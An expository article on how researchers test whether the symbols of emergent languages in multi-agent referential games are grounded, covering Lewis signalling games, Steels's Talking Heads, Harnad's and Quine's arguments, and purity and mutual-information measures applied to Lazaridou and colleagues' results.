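# Measuring whether emergent languages are grounded, and why they are hard to compare with natural language

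## Referential games and the meanings of "grounded"

An emergent language is a code that artificial agents develop from scratch because a shared task rewards communication. The agents start with meaningless symbols, in practice just numbered slots. Any meaning these symbols acquire comes from the agents' attempts to coordinate. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Emergent Language*, give two main reasons for studying such codes. Simulated agents might help explain how human language evolved, and agents that learn to use language on their own might one day communicate with people in something like natural language. For either purpose, it matters whether the symbols refer to anything in the agents' surroundings. This is hard to determine because there is no dictionary for the code.

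The usual test bed is the referential game, in which one agent's message must let another agent pick one item out of several. A later version of the same survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), covers 181 papers and lists more of them under referential games than under any other game type. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) still treats the one-round version as a standard benchmark. The format comes from the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which one player observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other acts on it. According to the summary in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lewis took a signal's meaning to be the convention that the two players settle into.

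### One round of the game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set up a simple version that many later experiments have modified. Their materials were 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. A round goes like this:

1. A program draws two concepts at random, say dog and car, and one photograph of each. It makes one photograph the target, here the dog. The car becomes the distractor, the item from which the receiver must tell the target apart.
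2. Both agents get both photographs. The sender also learns which one is the target, because the program always feeds it the target first. The receiver gets the pair in random order.
3. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, which held 10 symbols in some runs and 100 in others. Suppose it sends symbol 37.
4. The receiver takes in symbol 37 along with the two photographs and points to one of them.
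5. If the receiver points to the dog, both agents earn a payoff of 1. If it points to the car, both earn 0.

The agents are small neural networks, and words such as "sees" and "points" are shorthand for their inputs and outputs. The sender computes a score for every symbol in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol from them. The receiver converts the symbol and each photograph into short lists of numbers, measures how well the symbol's list matches each photograph's list, and favours the better match. Instead of raw pixels, both agents receive each photograph as a list of up to 4,096 numbers, produced by a separate vision network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects. The agents therefore start with no language, but their visual input already reflects a good deal of human sorting, which may partly explain any match between their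 symbols and human categories.

With two candidates, a receiver that ignored the symbol and guessed would still be right half the time. With N equally likely candidates, this chance level is 1 in N. Communication success, the share of games in which the receiver finds the target, should be compared with chance, because 60 per cent is only slightly above chance with two candidates but far above it with a hundred. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents came close to 100 per cent.

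### How the agents learn

At first the sender chooses symbols at random and the receiver guesses at random, but trial and error can turn this into a code. Suppose that in an early round the sender happens to send symbol 37 for a dog, the receiver happens to point to the dog, and both receive a reward of 1. Training then makes the sender slightly more likely to send symbol 37 for similar inputs, and the receiver slightly more likely to choose similar photographs when it receives that symbol. Over tens of thousands of games, these chance successes develop into a convention. Lazaridou and colleagues trained the networks with Reinforce, a standard rule that changes a network's settings in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed.

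Trial and error gets harder as messages get longer. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) let the sender write messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows about 10^56 possibilities. Any feasible number of games covers only a tiny fraction of these, so estimates of which choices led to success are very noisy. The receiver also changes during training, so a message that worked earlier may not work later.

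Their alternative was to pass gradients through the channel. Neural networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards through every step of a calculation, using the gradient, a slope that shows which way to adjust each setting. This fails when the sender chooses a symbol, because a tiny change in its scores either leaves the choice as it was or flips it to another symbol, so there is no slope to follow. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax method still sends the receiver a discrete symbol, but it calculates the gradient as if the message had been a smooth blend of all the symbols, weighted roughly by their probabilities, which does have a slope. The resulting gradient is biased, but Havrylov and Titov checked it against an estimate of the true one and found that after 400 updates it pointed in a broadly correct direction more than 99 per cent of the time.

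Trial and error usually took about five times as many updates to settle as this method did. It also produced less effective codes, except when messages were a single symbol long, when its codes were more effective. If the agents sent the blends themselves during training, success fell by up to 20 per cent when they had to switch to discrete symbols at test time. A blend can carry far more information than a symbol, and the agents had come to depend on it.

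Whichever method trains the agents, the score depends only on whether the receiver identifies the target and has no term for categories such as dogs or cars.

### Variants

Researchers have altered nearly every part of this set-up, and the alterations affect what a symbol could come to mean.

- The sender may see the distractors or only the target. *Emergence of Writing Systems Through Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2019), whose agents paint brushstrokes instead of sending numbered symbols, uses the names "distractor-aware" and "distractor-agnostic" for the two kinds of sender. Only a distractor-aware sender can tailor its message to the particular item it has to rule out. (The "agnostic sender" of Lazaridou and colleagues is something else: it sees both photographs, and the label refers to how its network combines them.)
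- The two agents may see the same photograph of the target or two different photographs of one concept. In the second version of the game that Lazaridou and colleagues ran, the sender might see a Chihuahua where the receiver sees a Boston terrier, so that a code based on the details of one picture is of no use.
- The receiver may face many candidates. Havrylov and Titov used 127 distractors, which brings the chance level below 1 per cent.
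- The message may be one symbol or a sequence, of fixed or variable length.
- The agents may belong to a population. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), every interaction pairs two agents from a larger group and assigns them the roles of speaker and listener, so a private code between two partners does not get far.
- In a reconstruction game there are no candidates at all. The receiver must rebuild the target from the message, and its score depends on how close the copy comes to the original.

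*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) places referential and reconstruction games at opposite ends of one spectrum. As a referential game adds candidates, it becomes more like reconstruction, and once the candidates include everything the target could have been, picking the target is as hard as rebuilding it. The agents in that work are large language models, which have already learned human language. Using such agents is a recent change. Most experiments on grounding use small networks that start with no language, which makes it easier to tell where a symbol's meaning came from.

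### The Talking Heads

Experiments of this kind predate neural agents. Luc Steels began work on artificial vocabularies in the mid-1990s, and *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the large public trial that followed in 1999. Pairs of cameras on motorised mounts faced a white board with coloured geometric figures on it. Software agents travelled over the internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, took control of a camera and played a guessing game. The speaker chose a figure and produced a word, and the hearer turned its camera towards the figure it took the word to mean. Over four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games, mostly with a success rate between 70 and 80 per cent. They built up 500 concepts and 8,000 words, including "wogglesplat" for "left". About 100 words made up the core vocabulary.

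Some words came from members of the public, who could log in and teach the agents, which is how "rouge" came to mean red. Steels also regrets that the team lacked the people to collect and analyse the data more fully. But the agents' meanings could be inspected directly, because each agent kept an explicit list of its categories and the words it linked to them. Steels could look up "wogglesplat" and find that it meant a horizontal position in the leftmost quarter of the scene. A neural sender keeps no such list. What it has learned about a symbol is spread over thousands of numerical parameters, so researchers have to infer what the symbol refers to from how the agents use it.

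### Three senses of "grounded"

Researchers hope to find that the symbols are grounded, but people in neighbouring fields use "grounded" to mean different things.

The philosophical use of "grounded" goes back to *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which Harnad asked how symbols inside a system could mean something to the system itself, rather than only to the people who interpret them. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to perception, so that "horse" names a category the system can recognize from its sensory input. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes the goal as intrinsic meaning and notes that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Intrinsic meaning is a demanding standard, and it depends partly on what happens inside the system.

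The survey *Emergent Language* uses a more modest definition, counting a language as grounded when it is closely tied to its environment, for instance "tightly bound to environmental concepts and objects". Symbol 37 would be grounded in this sense if the sender used it for dogs across many games, whatever the photograph or distractor. An outsider can check this by comparing symbols with the items they accompany, without settling whether the network understands anything. The survey allows that agents might ground a language in concepts of their own, which would be much harder to measure.

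Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" in another sense, for the process of building up common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold mutually. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) give the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet, who need a large stock of common ground to agree on the piece, come in together and match each other's loudness. Clark and Brennan stress that partners must update their common ground from moment to moment. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) compares this sense with the use of "grounding" in language processing for a link between text and an image or a knowledge base, and argues that the psychologists' definition is broader and includes the other.

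The Talking Heads experiment illustrates the difference between the last two senses. When a hearer chose the wrong figure, the speaker pointed to the right one and both agents adjusted their word lists. That repair resembles what Clark and Brennan describe, although human partners do much more of it. The resulting link between "wogglesplat" and the left side of the board is grounding in the survey's sense. In the game that Lazaridou and colleagues designed, the sender sends one symbol and the round ends with the guess, so the agents cannot check that they have understood each other, but a symbol can still become firmly linked to dogs.

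Havrylov and Titov also write about grounding a code in natural language, by which they mean pushing its messages to resemble English. They call one version of this weak, since a message can look like English while the word "red" in it has nothing to do with red things. Tests of emergent languages mostly concern grounding in the survey's sense, the tie between symbols and the objects and concepts in the agents' environment. From here on, "grounded" means this unless noted otherwise.

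### Entropy and mutual information

Those tests often use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum covers all outcomes. If a sender uses four symbols equally often, its symbol use has an entropy of 2 bits, because someone guessing the next symbol would need two yes-or-no questions. A sender that always sends the same symbol has an entropy of 0. Entropy measures only variety, so a sender that picked among four symbols at random, with equal probability, would also score 2 bits.

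Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For a symbol S and the category C of the target, it is I(S; C) = H(C) − H(C|S), the uncertainty about the category before seeing the symbol minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that half of all targets are animals and half are vehicles, so the uncertainty about the category is 1 bit. If the sender uses symbol 1 for every animal and symbol 2 for every vehicle, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it uses both symbols equally often for each category, the mutual information is 0, even though the entropy of its symbols is still 1 bit. A sender that uses the expected symbol three times out of four for both categories reaches only about 0.19 bits, much less than the 75% might suggest.

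The result also depends on which categories the researcher chose. If the two symbols follow colour, and red and blue are equally common among animals and vehicles, the messages carry one bit of information about colour and none about whether the target is alive.

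## What winning the game proves

The agents that Lazaridou and colleagues trained picked the right photograph almost every time, so their symbols must have given the receiver some information. This doesn't prove that the symbols meant "dog" or "car", because in theory one can write down codes that win just as often and correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

### Signalling systems

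In *Convention* (1969), Lewis wanted to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody ever met to agree on one, since such a meeting would already have needed a language. He began with coordination problems that need not involve words. For example, two people are cut off during a telephone call and both want to resume it. It matters little who rings back, as long as the other waits. Lewis calls a combination of choices an equilibrium if no one could have done better by changing only their own choice. The telephone case has two equilibria, one in which the original caller rings and the other waits, and one in which they do the reverse.

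The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes Lewis's view that a convention is an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring problem of this sort. For example, drivers keep to the right because other drivers do. The solution is arbitrary in the sense that everyone would prefer to follow some other regularity, such as driving on the left, if almost everyone else did.

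A signalling game applies the same idea to messages. Suppose the sender can see whether it is raining, and the receiver, who cannot, must pack an umbrella or a sun hat. Both players win if the item suits the weather. The sender can send 0 or 1, so it has four possible policies (0 for rain and 1 for sun, the reverse, always 0, always 1). The receiver also has four ways of responding, which makes 16 combinations. If rain and sun are equally likely, two combinations always win, two always lose and the other twelve win half the time.

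The two perfect combinations are signalling systems. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the same pair: each message goes with one state, or the messages swap places. Signal 0 means rain in one system and sun in the other, and neither the weather nor the signal favours either. With more states the choice widens. Given equal numbers of states, signals and actions, any one-to-one pairing will do, so four states already allow 24 signalling systems. The meaning of a signal therefore depends entirely on the system the players reach. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), the philosopher Brian Skyrms located the birth of meaning in exactly this event, when agents converge on one of several possible systems. (Whether signal 0 then describes the rain or orders the umbrella is a further question, which only games with richer actions can address.)

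Not every equilibrium is a signalling system. If the sender always sends 0 and the receiver always packs the umbrella, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The receiver ignores the signal, and would learn nothing by paying attention because the signal never varies. In this pooling equilibrium, the players win half the time. With three kinds of weather, they can also get stuck in partial pooling, where rain has its own signal but sun and snow share one, and they win two rounds in three.

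In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms recalls claiming in 1996 that the emergence of meaning is a "moral certainty". His reason was that signalling systems are the only stable end points when states, signals and actions are equal in number and strategies spread according to how well they do. Simulations with other learning rules are less encouraging. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Barrett reports that simple trial-and-error learning always approached a signalling system with two states, but that pooling, where different states share a signal, could evolve with more than two. Unequal odds among the states made pooling more likely. They also make it easier to win without communicating. If it rains nine days in ten, a receiver who always packs the umbrella wins 90 per cent of rounds without any communication. Communication success therefore counts as evidence of anything only if it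 beats the best score available to a receiver that ignores the message, which may be well above one in N with N states.

Emergent codes fit Lewis's notion of an equilibrium better than his full definition of a convention. The full definition requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone conforms, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two small networks that adjust their parameters after each reward have no such knowledge. Huttegger (2007) treats meaning as emerging from interactions between agents with limited computing power and limited information about the game, which describes training more closely.

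### Two codes with the same score

In Lewis's game, the receiver must find the one correct action for each state. A referential game is easier for the receiver, which only has to tell the target from the distractor. The sender can therefore use one symbol for many different targets, and it matters which targets share a symbol.

An example game uses 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. The sender has four symbols. In each round a program draws two different objects at random and makes one the target. The sender sees only the target and the receiver sees both.

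Code A names the colour: symbol 1 for red, 2 for blue, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. Code B assigns the symbols like this:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Green | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The table is a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Symbol 1 covers the red circle, the blue square, the green triangle and the yellow star. Any two objects that share a symbol differ in both colour and shape.

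Under either code, the target shares its symbol with three of the other 15 objects. In 12 cases out of 15, the distractor has a different symbol, and a receiver that knows the code always picks the target. In the other 3, the symbol fits both objects and the receiver has to guess. The success rate for both codes is therefore 12/15 + (3/15 × 1/2) = 90 per cent. No code with four symbols can do better in this game, because four equal groups make the target and distractor least likely to share a symbol.

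The codes also carry the same amount of information. Sixteen equally likely objects amount to 4 bits of uncertainty. A symbol from either code narrows them to four candidates, which leaves 2 bits, so the symbol carries 2 bits about the object. Under code A the symbol determines the colour, so it carries 2 bits about colour. Under code B every group contains all four colours once, so the symbol carries 0 bits about colour, and it carries 0 bits about shape too. But the symbol and the colour together identify the object. For example, symbol 1 and "red" leave only the red circle. All the information in code B is about combinations of colour and shape, so a statistic that scores symbols against colour labels gives code A the maximum score and code B zero.

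*A model of interaction semantics* (2020) objects to measuring meaning in bits for a similar reason. Two signals can each carry one bit about someone's actions and still mean very different things. A signal can also carry information without being used successfully. Suppose the sender follows code A but the receiver has the colours crossed, and reads the symbol for red as blue, the symbol for blue as green, and so on. The symbol still carries 2 bits about the target's colour, but the pair now wins only 11 games in 30, which is worse than guessing. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out more generally that signals would keep their informational content, in Skyrms's sense, even if their users achieved nothing with them. They look for a further kind of content in how the consequences of actions stabilise a signal's use. Codes A and B both have this content too, since both win and the wins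 reinforce them.

Code B is arbitrary, meaning that it separates items well enough to win but does not group them by any concept. There are many such codes, since 16 objects can be split into four groups of four in 2,627,625 ways, of which one follows colour and one follows shape. Every split wins 90 per cent of games. Lewis observes that a combination that is best for everyone must be an equilibrium, so all of these splits are equilibria.

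We can't tell from that count what agents will learn. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so if it represents red things similarly, it can learn a code like A more easily than a code like B. If agents end up with colour words, the reason is their inputs and architecture, because the reward is the same whether or not they use colour words.

### A code that names nothing

Suppose next that the sender sees both objects, as in the game that Lazaridou and colleagues built, and that the agents share an arbitrary ranking of all 16 objects. The yellow star might rank first, the red circle second and the green circle third. In code C, the sender sends one symbol if the target ranks higher than the distractor and another if it ranks lower.

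No two objects have the same rank, so the receiver always knows which one the sender means. Code C wins 100 per cent of games with two symbols, while codes A and B win 90 per cent with four. There are 16 factorial possible rankings, about 21 trillion, and all of them work.

The sender uses "higher" for 15 of the 16 objects at one time or another, and "lower" for 15 of them too. The red circle, for example, gets one symbol beside the green circle and the other beside the yellow star. The mutual information between symbols and objects is about a third of a bit, because objects near the top of the ranking get "higher" more often, but nobody could learn from the symbol alone what kind of thing the target was.

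Code C is relational, meaning that its symbols compare the target with the distractor without naming either. A relational code need not be opaque. If the agents had ranked the objects by brightness, "higher" would mean "the brighter one", which is an ordinary way for people to talk. Code C is opaque because its scale matches no property that a person would pick out. Later experiments found signs that trained agents do rely on comparisons of this general kind.

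### What Harnad's argument demands

An obvious objection is that codes B and C only simulate naming and lack something that real symbols have. Harnad (1990) offered an account of what that might be.

1. A symbol system is a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, together with explicit rules for combining and rearranging them. The rules look only at the shapes. Someone can nonetheless give the whole system a consistent interpretation, as when the strings of a program stand for people and salaries.
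2. The interpretation comes from outside. Harnad relies here on John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules and returns perfect Chinese answers. The answers mean something to readers outside the room and nothing to the person producing them.
3. Adding symbols does not help. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would go from one meaningless string to another for ever. Codebreakers manage something similar with lost scripts only because they already have a language and know the world.
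4. Some symbols must therefore connect to something that is not a symbol, and the connection has to belong to the system itself. Harnad thinks one cannot simply attach a camera to a finished symbol system, because picking out the things its symbols refer to is most of the problem.
5. Categorisation supplies the connection. Harnad separates two abilities here. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs differ and by how much, which is a relative judgment. To identify is to give one response, a name, to a whole class of inputs, which is an absolute judgment. Identification requires a detector for the features that reliably separate members of the class from everything they could be confused with.
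6. Names that rest on such detectors can pass their grounding on. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first sight.

The second premise has drawn the most criticism. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, repeats the common objection that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person inside does not. Müller thinks Searle's argument survives in a weaker form, as a demand for an explanation of how the whole could understand when the part that handles the symbols does not.

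Harnad proposed that neural networks could find the features in the fifth premise by learning from feedback on examples that are easy to confuse. A referential game looks like this kind of training, with the distractors as the confusable examples. The big difference is that a sender learns only whether the receiver guessed right, while Harnad's networks learn from the correct names.

Code A does well on the fifth premise. Its user gives the same response to every red object, whatever the distractor, and a single detectable feature explains why. A red hexagon, which was not among the 16 objects, would also get symbol 1.

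Code B is a more awkward case. It also gives one response to a fixed class of inputs, and a network could learn a detector for each class, so it identifies things under a literal reading of the fifth premise. It provides no way to label a red hexagon, because its grid has no column for hexagons, but Harnad never says that a category has to be one people find natural. The sixth premise doesn't rule out code B either, because combining symbols from two suitably chosen Latin squares singles out one object in 16, just as combining a colour symbol with a shape symbol does. Code B therefore has the tie to the world that Harnad's conditions require, although its categories mean nothing to us.

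Code C fails at the fifth premise because its symbols only compare two items and never assign an item to a class. This is close to Harnad's point that one can discriminate things without knowing what they are. Still, the agents could not use code C unless each of them could place every object in the shared ranking, so they must recognise the objects internally, and any grounding is in the networks rather than in the symbols.

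None of the codes is a symbol system in Harnad's full sense. Names alone, however well connected, are "an inert taxonomy" until they can be combined into statements, and codes A, B and C have no statements. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, also judges that the step from symbols that point at things to symbols that relate to one another needs the most research. Harnad also saw the risk of reading too much into small tasks, and suggested that experimenters might train both apes and computers in a Chinese code to guard against their own interpretations. The numbered symbols of an emergent language provide part of that protection, but a researcher removes it by labelling symbol 37 "dog".

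### Who put the meaning there

If agents did arrive at code A, a sceptic could still ask where its concept of colour came from. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) turns this worry into a requirement called the zero semantical commitment condition. An artificial agent may have its own sensors, algorithms and computing power, but it may not start with built-in meanings, and nobody who already has meanings may give it any later. Taddeo and Floridi concluded that all eight proposals they reviewed violated this condition.

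Harnad's own proposal is among them. They imagine a camera-equipped agent called PERC that is supposed to form the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from labelled examples, the person who chose the labels has supplied the category. If the network looks for patterns unaided, it still needs built-in biases, and someone outside has to check whether the patterns make sense. Suppose PERC lets one white horse stand for all horses. They ask what makes it represent horses rather than whiteness. The same problem arises with the 16 objects, since a red circle is an equally good example of red, of circles and of group 1 in code B.

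Most referential games fail this standard because of how they are set up. In the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, for example, the agents started from a vision network's sorting of the photographs, and the designers chose the concepts and the payoff.

The condition may be too strict for anything to satisfy. Müller argues that symbols need a difference between right and wrong use, that this requires goals, and that the condition appears to forbid goals, whether inborn or supplied from outside. Taddeo and Floridi's *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) proposes a solution in which the first meanings are internal states that go with the agent's actions. Müller replies that such an agent either has goals, which violates the condition, or has no more meaning in it than a sunflower turning towards the light. If Müller is right, the condition is no use as a test, but experimenters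 can still use it to list what the agents were given in advance.

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) agreed with critics that some robots get their meanings from people. Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach a pyramid, but its programmers had worked out the meaning of "pyramid" and coded it in. Robots that learn words from labelled examples also depend on people for meanings. Steels considered the grounding problem solved only when agents made their own categories and words.

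Steels's evidence was a colour guessing game. Robots walked up to a table of colour samples, and the speaker chose one. It looked for a colour category that included the chosen sample and excluded the others, and created one if none fit. It named the category with a word it had invented, such as "wabado", and the hearer pointed to a sample. Success strengthened the link between word and category, and failure weakened it. In a population of 20 agents, the success rate rose from chance to nearly total. Steels calls this rise the "objective test" of the claim that the agents had grounded their symbols.

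Winning the game is a weak test of grounding because, as codes A and B show, success does not distinguish a colour word from a Latin-square group. The support for Steels's conclusion comes from the design of the agents. Each category was a region around a typical colour, so it covered neighbouring shades, and the agents could hardly have formed groups as scattered as those in code B. Researchers could also inspect the categories, as in the Talking Heads experiment. A neural sender has neither safeguard. By Taddeo and Floridi's standard, however, the rule that categories must be compact regions is itself a built-in bias.

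Müller asks for whom "success" is success, given that the programmers defined it, and then proposes splitting the problem in two. The hard part is how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which is bound up with consciousness and which robot experiments do not address. The easy part is to explain and reproduce what meaning does in behaviour. Tests of emergent languages belong to the easy part, which is still difficult because codes A and B produce the same behaviour in the training game.

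### Gavagai

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that human words have this problem too. He imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, and so is a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. A speaker who meant any of these would say "gavagai" on the same occasions. Pointing does not help, since pointing at the rabbit is also pointing at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and each reading of "gavagai" can be made to fit the answer by translating "same" differently.

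Quine concluded that no fact settles which translation is correct. Many philosophers resist this and accept only the weaker claim that evidence from use leaves more than one reading open. Even if only the weaker claim is true, observing when a symbol occurs can't prove that it means "dog" rather than "undetached dog parts", so we can't demand that proof of an emergent language. The same limit applies to the English word "dog".

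The doubts about codes A, B and C are more ordinary because tests can settle them. Seeing which objects get which symbol separates A from B, and changing the distractor while keeping the target exposes C. Researchers can also separate properties that merely happen to occur together. If every red object in the game is also large, they can make a small red one and see which symbol the sender chooses. Quine's linguist cannot separate "rabbit" from "rabbit parts" this way, because nobody can produce a rabbit without its parts. In practice the linguist writes "rabbit" and is seldom wrong, since people share bodies, needs and a habit of naming whole things. A researcher who writes "dog" beside symbol 37 is assuming that the network is similar to people in these ways, which it may not be.

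## Statistics linking symbols to labelled objects

The most direct way to find out what symbol 37 refers to is to record which targets the sender uses it for. If people have already labelled those targets, for example as "dog", "mammal" or "red", a researcher can calculate how closely the symbols follow the labels. These labels replace the dictionary that an emergent language lacks. Counting the colours of each symbol's targets immediately distinguishes codes A and B, although they win equally often. Turning such counts into one number that means the same thing for every code is harder, and researchers have proposed several measures.

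### Purity

To calculate purity, one groups the objects by the symbol the sender uses for them most often, finds the commonest category in each group, and counts the objects that belong to it:

purity = (1/N) × Σ (number of objects in group k that belong to its majority category)

N is the number of objects, and the sum covers all groups. With colours as labels, code A has a purity of 100 per cent. Under code B, each group contains one object of each colour, so no colour covers more than one object in four and the purity is 25 per cent.

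A code can reach 100 per cent purity even if its symbols don't match the labelled categories, though. Suppose a sender has 16 symbols and gives every object its own, like a list of proper names. Each group in this code (code D) contains a single object, so it is perfectly pure whatever the labels are. Purity can't fall below the share of the largest category, which is the score for putting everything in one group. Between these limits, it tends to rise with the number of symbols in use.

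For this reason Lazaridou and colleagues always compared purity with a chance level. They shuffled the symbols randomly among the objects, keeping the number of objects per symbol the same, and calculated the purity. For 16 objects in four groups of four, shuffling gives an average purity of 49 per cent, because a random group of four usually contains at least two objects of one colour. Code A scores 51 points above this level and code D equals it. Code B scores 24 points below it because it spreads the colours more evenly than random shuffling does.

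### Two games with photographs

The 463 concepts in Lazaridou and colleagues' games belong to 20 broader categories, such as mammal, weapon and vehicle, that psychologists had already drawn up. If the agents learned general concepts, a sender should use the same symbol for bayonets and guns and a different one for cows.

The experimenters built two kinds of sender. The "agnostic" sender feeds the two photographs' lists of numbers into an ordinary network layer, while the "informed" sender has small filters that compare the two lists position by position. Each list held either the 4,096 numbers from the vision network's second-to-last layer or the 1,000 numbers from its final layer, which are its probabilities for 1,000 object classes that people had named. In the first game both agents got the same photographs, and in the second they got different photographs of the same two concepts.

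After 50,000 training games, the test games gave these results. The last column is the purity minus the chance level, in percentage points.

| Game | Sender | Image input | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Informed | Final layer | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27 |
| Same photographs | Informed | 4,096 numbers | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
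| Same photographs | Informed | Final layer | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% | 18 |
| Same photographs | Informed | 4,096 numbers | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Same photographs | Agnostic | Final layer | 100 | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Same photographs | Agnostic | 4,096 numbers | 10 | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Same photographs | Agnostic | Final layer | 10 | 2 | 99% | 20% | 15 |
| Same photographs | Agnostic | 4,096 numbers | 100 | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
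| Different photographs | Informed | 4,096 numbers | 100 | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Different photographs | Informed | 4,096 numbers | 10 | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
| Different photographs | Agnostic | 4,096 numbers | 100 | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Different photographs | Agnostic | 4,096 numbers | 10 | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

Purity was significantly above chance in every run, so the symbols were related to the categories. The highest purity, 46 per cent, was for a sender whose input consisted of probabilities for human-named classes, so some of that purity must have come from the input.

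Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether the informed sender's larger vocabulary was a set of synonyms by tabulating how often the sender used each symbol for each pair of photographs. If the symbols were synonyms, their columns would be nearly identical, and one or two dimensions would be enough to capture the table. It took about 50, so the symbols did differ in use, with some redundancy.

In the first game, the agnostic senders all used only two symbols, though some had 100 available, and they won 99 per cent of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues looked at the objects that went with each symbol and described the code as a noisy division into living and non-living things. They noted that some psychologists regard this as the most basic division in human concepts.

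A division of that kind can't produce 99 per cent success. If every object had a fixed symbol, the target and the distractor would share a symbol in about half of all games at best, when the two symbols split the objects evenly. The receiver would have to guess in those games, so the pair would win at most about 75 per cent overall. The sender must therefore have changed its symbol for the same object depending on the distractor, as in code C. Purity doesn't reflect this because it counts only each object's most frequent symbol. If the agents ranked objects on some scale on which animals tended to come above tools, for example, animals would mostly get one symbol and tools the other, and the groups would look like a noisy split between living and non-living things. The informed senders with 10 symbols must also have used the distractor to some extent, since 10 fixed symbols allow at most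 about 95 per cent success and these pairs won 100 per cent of games.

The chance margins of the two-symbol senders in the first game are also inconsistent with their purity. A purity of 21 per cent and a margin of 15 points imply a chance level of 6 per cent, which is too low. With two groups, purity can't exceed the combined share of the two largest categories, so the largest category must contain at least 10.5 per cent of the objects, and any grouping, even a random one, has at least that purity. Either the column contains a mistake or it calculates chance differently. The second game's figures imply a chance level of 16 per cent for two symbols, which is possible and would cut the first game's margin to about 5 points.

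Lazaridou and colleagues expected the second game to encourage more general meanings, and they report a small rise in purity. Raw purity rose in all four settings that the two games share. For the informed sender with 100 symbols and the same 4,096-number input, it went from 41 to 45 per cent. But this sender used 43 symbols instead of 38 and the chance level rose from 18 to 24 per cent, so its margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21. With 10 symbols, the informed sender's margin rose from 17 points to 19. The agnostic senders' margins fell, but their starting figures are doubtful. With only one figure for each setting, a two-point gain and a two-point loss are not evidence that changing the photographs made the symbols more conceptual.

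The success rates are better evidence. The informed pairs won 100 per cent of games even when the two agents saw different photographs, so their codes can't have depended on the details of one picture. The codes may still have depended on visual features that most pictures of a concept share.

### Mutual information scores

Mutual information between symbols and labels, measured in bits, has no fixed upper limit, so researchers usually divide it by the average of the two entropies:

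nMI = I(S; C) / ½(H(S) + H(C))

This normalised mutual information runs from 0 to 1. For colour labels code A scores 1 and code B scores 0.

Low values of this statistic are misleading. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained agents on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The agents had no ready-made vision network, so they learned to process images as they played. In each game, the sender sent one of 2,048 symbols and the receiver chose among 128 photographs. Some pairs saw identical copies of the target. For other pairs, the experimenters randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copy so that the two differed.

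On about 50,000 new photographs, a pair trained with altered copies scored an nMI of 0.58, and a pair trained with identical copies scored 0.50. The two pairs differed much more when Dessì and colleagues replaced all the photographs with random noise, a check that Bouchacourt and Baroni had devised. The pair trained with altered copies found the target only 0.8 per cent of the time, which is chance. The pair trained with identical copies still found it 43 per cent of the time, so its symbols must have followed low-level details of the image to a large extent.

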